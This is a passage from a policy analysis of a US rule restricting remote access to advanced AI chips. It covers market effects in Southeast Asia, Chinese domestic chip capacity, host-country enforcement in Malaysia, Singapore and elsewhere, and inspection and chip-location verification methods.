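The rule's immediate effects are hard to separate from those of the Megaspeed affair. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November, before BIS released the rule's text, that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. The lenders were presumably reacting to the investigation and to rumours of new controls.

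After the text became public, shares in YTL Power, which builds AI data centres with Nvidia, fell nearly 10% on 17 November, and its parent company's shares fell 8%, according to Latiff and Kok (2026), in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*. Two days later, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, though shipments already in transit on 19 November may still arrive until 21 December.

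By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the value of Tencent's Japanese contract. At the same price per chip, it would represent some 390,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of King's estimate, but this is only a rough guide because contracts vary so much in length.

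"Delayed or cancelled" also combines two different outcomes. A provider waiting for a licence may sign the same contract in March. One that has cancelled may rent the same chips to an Indian or American company, in which case the Chinese customer loses compute but the data centre loses little. The total will be more useful once SemiAnalysis or someone else separates the two.

According to the same summary, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and keep serving overseas users from data centres abroad. This would make sense under the rule, because splitting chips among small, unconnected sites hampers training much more than serving users. No large Chinese developer seems to have announced such a move. Lau told investors that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, but executives have reasons to sound confident, and he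 had just said that Tencent's training would probably slip.

Three weeks of evidence mostly shows what companies have announced and what investors fear. Better evidence will come after 17 February, the date by which existing providers must have licences or stop, and when Chinese companies report how much they spent on computing and what they released.

### Chinese chips and Chinese clouds

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for most of this estimate, with 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to a little over three quarters of an H100, and 600,000 older 910B chips, each equivalent to about a third. Alibaba's chip company is next, with 470,000 chips equivalent to only 70,500 H100s in total. Alibaba has since launched a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive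 calls the most powerful in China.

These conversions use each chip's advertised top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Memory, software and the links between chips also determine how fast a model trains, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Huawei's chips perform as specified. The measure can also understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia's H20 counts for only about 15% of an H100, yet ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at running finished models because of its large memory bandwidth.

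Two data centres in Inner Mongolia show how much electricity large sites with Huawei chips use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's own site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 megawatts. That is 2.1 and 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, against roughly 0.7 for a server full of B200s. A Chinese site therefore needs two and a half to three times as much electricity as B200 servers for the same nominal speed. That would matter a great deal in Singapore, where land and power are scarce, but less in Inner Mongolia.

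Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle either. Replacing all 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would take about $46 billion at the Ulanqab site's estimated cost. Alibaba alone spent $7.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. Chip supply is the tighter limit, since Chinese makers are short of both advanced factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese cloud companies abroad are a weaker substitute than they may appear. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes their expansion in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But a cloud company headquartered in China needs an American licence for advanced Nvidia chips wherever it builds, so a customer who moved from a Malaysian provider to Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia would not escape American export controls. The move would help only if the Chinese company brought Chinese chips,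 which are already in short supply in China.

Other non-American chips are even less of an alternative. Outside China, the main alternatives to Nvidia come from AMD, Google and Amazon, all American companies. European, Japanese and Korean companies also design AI chips, but none seems to sell nearly as many as Chinese customers have been renting. A chip made in Taiwan with American equipment may fall under American rules anyway.

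The largest legal substitute would be Nvidia's H200. King reports that American licences cap sales at 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer, so nine customers buying their full quota would more than replace the 670,000. But after the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China. The American and Chinese governments could change that much faster than Huawei could build a factory.

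### How much could Chinese chips replace?

If Chinese companies lost all 670,000 rented H100-equivalents and turned to domestic chips, the share of that capacity they could replace in a year would depend on how many chips China makes, how many of them those companies could get, and how well the chips work in practice.

ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 H100-equivalents mostly covers about two years of production, or roughly 450,000 a year. In the low case, output stays at that level, a fifth of it is available to these companies, and the chips achieve 60% of their specified performance. In the high case, output doubles, half of it is available, and the chips achieve 90% of their specified performance. Apart from the starting output, these figures are guesses meant to span a plausible range.

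| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in a year (H100-equivalents) | 450,000 | 900,000 |
| Share available to companies that lost rentals | 20% | 50% |
| Real performance as a share of the specification | 60% | 90% |
| Usable replacement | 54,000 | 405,000 |
| Share of King's 670,000 | 8% | 60% |
| Share of ChinaTalk's 1,026,000 | 5% | 39% |

Even the high case leaves a large gap in the first year and would need about 800 megawatts at the Ulanqab site's efficiency, nearly four times what that site supplies now. The gap could close in the second or third year if output kept growing, but that would still be a serious delay for a laboratory that trains a new model every few months. Companies will not lose every rented chip, however, because BIS may grant some licences, small rentals remain unrestricted, and recommender systems are exempt.

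The calculation overstates how much Chinese chips would offset the lost rentals. Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab site to grow by 265,000 H100-equivalents, to 388,000, by the third quarter of 2027. That increase equals 40% of the lost rentals, but Epoch AI projected it before the rule, and ByteDance, if it is the user, was presumably going to have those chips as well as its rented ones. Only extra production caused by the rule, or chips that companies move from less valuable work, would replace rented compute. If restrictions speed up China's chip effort, as some argue, the rule would lead to more such production, but probably not within a year.

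Smuggling could fill more of the gap than domestic chips. If it continued at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, it would bring in 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 72% of King's figure. Most of that flow would also have existed without the rule, and recent prosecutions may have reduced it. But smugglers can respond to new demand much faster than chip factories, and they may be able to buy some of the Nvidia chips that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell.

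## Whether host countries cooperate and enforce

The US government can charge chip smugglers in Southeast Asia and cut off their supplies, but only local officials can enter a building there without the owner's consent.

Suppose BIS suspects that a company in Johor is renting 5,000 chips on behalf of a Chinese group. To check, someone must visit the data centre, read the operator's contracts and access logs, trace the tenant's owners through the Malaysian company register, and compare customs declarations with the machines in the racks. If the operator refuses, the US government can block its next order of chips, but only a Malaysian court can order a search. Malaysian police can arrest the managers only if they have broken Malaysian law.

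### How the five listed countries responded

Governments in all five countries that now need licences for advanced chips have responded to the remote access rule, and none has openly refused to cooperate. Some of the actions in the table came before the rule.

| Country | Public response | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | operators should comply | customs checks on imported chips; operators told not to serve seven blacklisted companies |
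| Singapore | studying the rule; wants "trusted access" for its companies | charges against three men over server purchases; a joint inspection of Megaspeed with American officials |
| Indonesia | reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects | a raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary at the FBI's request |
| Thailand | "prepared"; will look more closely at data centres | none reported |
| Brazil | assessing the impact | none reported |

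Malaysia's position changed considerably within a week. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed unit accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said "I cannot see what law" would apply if the company bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later he told operators to comply with the American rule and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. By then Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports.

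On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. The Malaysian trade ministry then had the country's investment authority tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Mustaffa. This seems to be the firmest step any host government has taken since the rule appeared, but it was fairly easy because an operator can check seven names quickly. Applying the rest of the rule is harder because it means tracing the ownership of every large tenant. Malaysia was also still unsure what Washington expected. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari asked American officials to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties.

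Singapore's response was more guarded. Two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They also said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls. But the enforcement they promised was against those who flout "our laws" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). A company could therefore break the American rule without giving Singapore's police a reason to act.

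Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a hub for moving American goods on to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia has said less about the new rule, but its officials had already raided Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in the year. They found unused server racks without the expected chips, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. American investigators could not have learned this from shipping papers.

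Brazil's government was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list, and considers a project at the port of Pecém the most likely reason. TikTok, which ByteDance created, plans a large data centre there. If that is the reason, Brazilian officials would need to know whether Washington objects to this one customer or to how Brazil supervises data centres in general.

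### China and the countries left off the list

China objects to losing access and to American interference in its dealings with other countries. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified a measure, but a host government still has to take the threat seriously because Beijing could target the host's exporters as well as the United States.

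Allies that are not on the list have less reason to respond, because they need licences only for data centres that serve large Chinese customers. The EU has told the US not to impose its China restrictions on Europe, but no European government seems to have instructed data centres to comply or refuse. Japan, where Tencent rented 15,000 chips from one provider, also appears to have given no public instructions. If Tencent is still using those chips, Japan could probably do more to enforce the rule by asking that provider for its records than Brazil could by inspecting all of its data centres.

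### What local law covers

Since July 2025, anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it to another country, has needed a permit under the country's Strategic Trade Act. They must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if the chips are not on Malaysia's control list and they know or suspect the chips will be misused. According to AsiaOne, Malaysia introduced the control after pressure from Washington.

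The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, whereas the remote access rule mostly covers chips that stay. Malaysian customs can seize 2,000 chips that a smuggler tries to ship to Shenzhen without a permit, but it has nothing to seize if an operator in Johor rents the same chips to a company in Shenzhen. Johari drew this distinction when he said that Malaysia had to ensure that importers used restricted chips domestically and did not re-export them. A Malaysian official could sincerely promise to enforce the country's law and still have no power over the rental.

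The permit's results are also unclear. In mid-November, customs officials were checking whether importers had since sent chips abroad. Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had traded or re-exported chips in breach of American rules. He wanted to see the shipping manifests before acting, because "we cannot simply accuse". No prosecution under the 2025 requirement seems to be public, which may mean few people break it or Malaysia has not looked very hard for violations.

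Singapore went further in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would ultimately use the servers they bought. The home affairs minister put the servers' value at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia. The charges concern the alleged lies, not the breach of an American export rule, which is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Fraud law is a workable basis for cooperation because a buyer who evades the controls usually has to lie to somebody, but it would not help against a data centre that openly rents to a Chinese company.

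The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 to give investigators more time, and there is no sign of a verdict yet. A lack of US help may be part of the reason. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over the server maker Super Micro, according to Garekar. American officials may have been protecting their own case, which led to charges in March 2026. But a host country that gets no evidence can hardly prosecute, and may then appear to tolerate evasion.

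None of the five countries appears to have a general law requiring data centres to identify the customers who rent their chips. Singapore's 2025 guidelines for cloud companies and data centres cover outages and cyber security. Malaysia is considering a law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips. These disclosures would help officials notice missing hardware, but as Johari described the law, it would not require the operator to name its tenants.

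If Malaysia required data centres to check their customers, it could build on existing rules. Malaysian companies have had to report their beneficial owners to the company register since April 2024, and banks already check customers under international anti-money-laundering standards. A data-centre supervisor could use the same records to trace ownership within Malaysia, though perhaps not beyond it.

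### What the hosts stand to lose

Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) for 86 data centre and cloud computing projects in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35.2% of all the investment it approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor across the economy, with about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore contributed around RM38 billion each, according to Mustaffa. Malaysia therefore has good reason to avoid offending Washington and almost as much reason to avoid driving Chinese investors away.

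Approved investment overstates what Malaysia would lose immediately, because companies have not yet spent all of it and some projects have no Chinese customers. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is only one person's estimate, but it gives an idea of what a minister hears from the industry before deciding how strictly to inspect it.

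Neutrality has also been good for business in South-east Asia. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's appeal as a place where American computing hardware could meet Chinese demand. A government that drops Chinese customers at Washington's request gives up part of that appeal.

Brazil has a different interest, because the licence requirement could affect the state's own plans. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, cites the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres it is encouraging through a scheme called Redata. Queiroz notes that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, rather than imposing a general embargo. A delay to the public supercomputer is unlikely to make Brazilian officials more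 willing to inspect private data centres.

### Objections about sovereignty and fairness

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He compared it to a Saudi investor wanting oil produced in Malaysia to be processed in Saudi Arabia. But he would not agree to bar companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had already told President Trump this in Manila.

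In this view, an investor may attach conditions to its own business, but a foreign government may not decide who else can invest. Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, so we can't infer from his answer what the country will do about Chinese companies that rent compute there. But the principle fits poorly with the remote access rule, because a Malaysian operator that buys American chips is a Malaysian business, and the rule restricts which customers it may serve in Malaysia.

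The complaint about fairness is mostly about the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local and other non-American operators need export licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Customers will notice if a local company has to wait months for permission to install chips that Amazon is already renting out, even if BIS eventually approves every application.

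BIS has a reasonable security argument for treating American companies somewhat differently. It can give them orders directly, and exporters must report shipments that use the exemption. But the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how well it checks its tenants. ByteDance, for example, has access to a large cluster in Johor through Oracle, an American company. Washington could instead exempt any operator that submits the same shipment reports and lets inspectors test its customer files. Singapore's request for "trusted access" may be a first attempt to get something similar.

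### What American inspectors can find out

BIS checks some exports after delivery through end-use checks, in which an American official visits the buyer, usually with the host government's agreement, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 such checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, across all kinds of controlled products. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom, in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The posting may have grown since. One officer spending three working days on each of Malaysia's 117 projects would need about a year and a half to visit them all once.

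Congress raised the agency's budget from about $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for 2026. That budget has to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement everywhere, and it is about a fifth of the value of Tencent's contract with one Japanese provider. More officers would help, but each would still need the host country's permission to work there.

A small team can check a large chip inventory by sampling it. Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips on its books and has secretly sold 2,000. An inspector who asks to see 50 chips, picked at random by serial number, will find at least one missing with a probability of 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If only 200 chips are gone, the probability falls to about 40%. The method works only if the inspector chooses the numbers on the spot, because an operator who had the list a week early could borrow chips from another site.

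Remote users are much harder to find. The racks look the same whoever is renting them, so an inspector has to identify tenants from contracts, invoices and log-in addresses, which the operator can withhold or falsify. A tenant in Shenzhen that used a local company and a private network connection through Singapore would leave no obvious sign of its location in the building.

A customer above the American threshold would not stand out by its size either. About 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips reach it, and they need a little over half a megawatt. Malaysia's approved data centre projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of around 200 megawatts each. One data centre could in principle hold a few hundred tenants above the threshold, each with its own chain of owners. An American officer on a three-day visit can sample a few of the tenants' files, but a local supervisor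 with a legal right to see all of them could check whether the same owner is behind several tenants.

BIS can put pressure on governments that block its checks. Since October 2022, if a host government has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company concerned on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. China had long delayed checks, but it let many go ahead in autumn 2022, and that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. This is good evidence that threatening a host's companies can get inspectors in, but weaker evidence that the host will then investigate anything itself.

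### What a chip's location can prove

Inspectors could avoid many visits if chips transmitted their rough location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check their location. Later that year Nvidia developed optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their own chips are.

A common proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). For a signal that has to go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

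maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, which is consistent with it being in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the message would only add delay.

The method has several limits. A slow response proves very little, because it may come from a distant chip or from a congested network. Somebody who extracts a chip's secret key could respond from Johor while the chip is in Shenzhen. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The lack of a response would be a warning, but it would not show where the chip had gone, and chips in storage or under repair don't respond either.

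Such location checks would still have been useful in the Megaspeed case, in which about 50,000 chips were not at the sites where Nvidia looked for them. Investigators could have learned within days which chips had stopped responding and concentrated on those. But the checks would add almost nothing for rented compute. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would pass every check because they would be where the provider said they were.

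Host governments may also dislike a system that gives Washington information about hardware in their territory. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and "back doors" in its chips, which Nvidia denied having. Sharing the results with the host's customs service would soften the objection and give the host a reason to take part. It could also have given Johari at least some of the evidence he was asking for.

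### From compliance to enforcement

Threats have brought the quickest cooperation so far. Malaysia introduced its export permit under American pressure, and it told data centres to avoid the seven companies soon after Washington blacklisted them. Malaysia could meet each demand with a single announcement. It is harder to pressure a host into checking hundreds of tenants year after year, because Washington cannot easily tell a careful inspection from a lazy one.

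Threats can discourage a host country from looking for violations. BIS may punish countries that "tolerate evasion", and a government that uncovers a large violation confirms that its country is a risky destination. Singapore had charged three men and inspected Megaspeed jointly with American officials, yet it still ended up on the list of five. Other governments could reasonably conclude that finding cases does not protect them. BIS could improve the incentive simply by stating that violations a host finds and reports will count in its favour.

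Trade benefits are better at getting host countries to promise cooperation than at getting them to carry out inspections. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that combined tariff concessions with a commitment to align with American export controls. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, which made the concessions worth less. Even a secure tariff cut rewards Malaysian exporters in general, most of which have nothing to do with data centres. Faster chip licences for data-centre operators that pass local inspections would reward the companies that have to comply with the controls.

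Giving these five countries a share in making the rules is the least tested option. It could include joint inspections, access to American evidence, and an exemption for local operators on the same terms as American ones. This would answer the complaint about fairness and give local officials cases they could prosecute. Washington would have to give up some secrecy and some of its cloud companies' current advantage, so it may prefer to keep making threats. On the evidence so far, threats can probably secure formal compliance, but active enforcement will also require a local law and some benefit to the host from enforcing it.

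Malaysia's proposed data-centre law is the nearest opportunity. If it required operators to identify every tenant above a threshold, officials would have legal grounds to investigate a case like Speedmatrix. Anwar could accept such a duty because operators could still serve Chinese companies, and he would probably insist that this remain so. The US government would then have to decide whether Malaysian records of lawful Chinese tenants were worth having.
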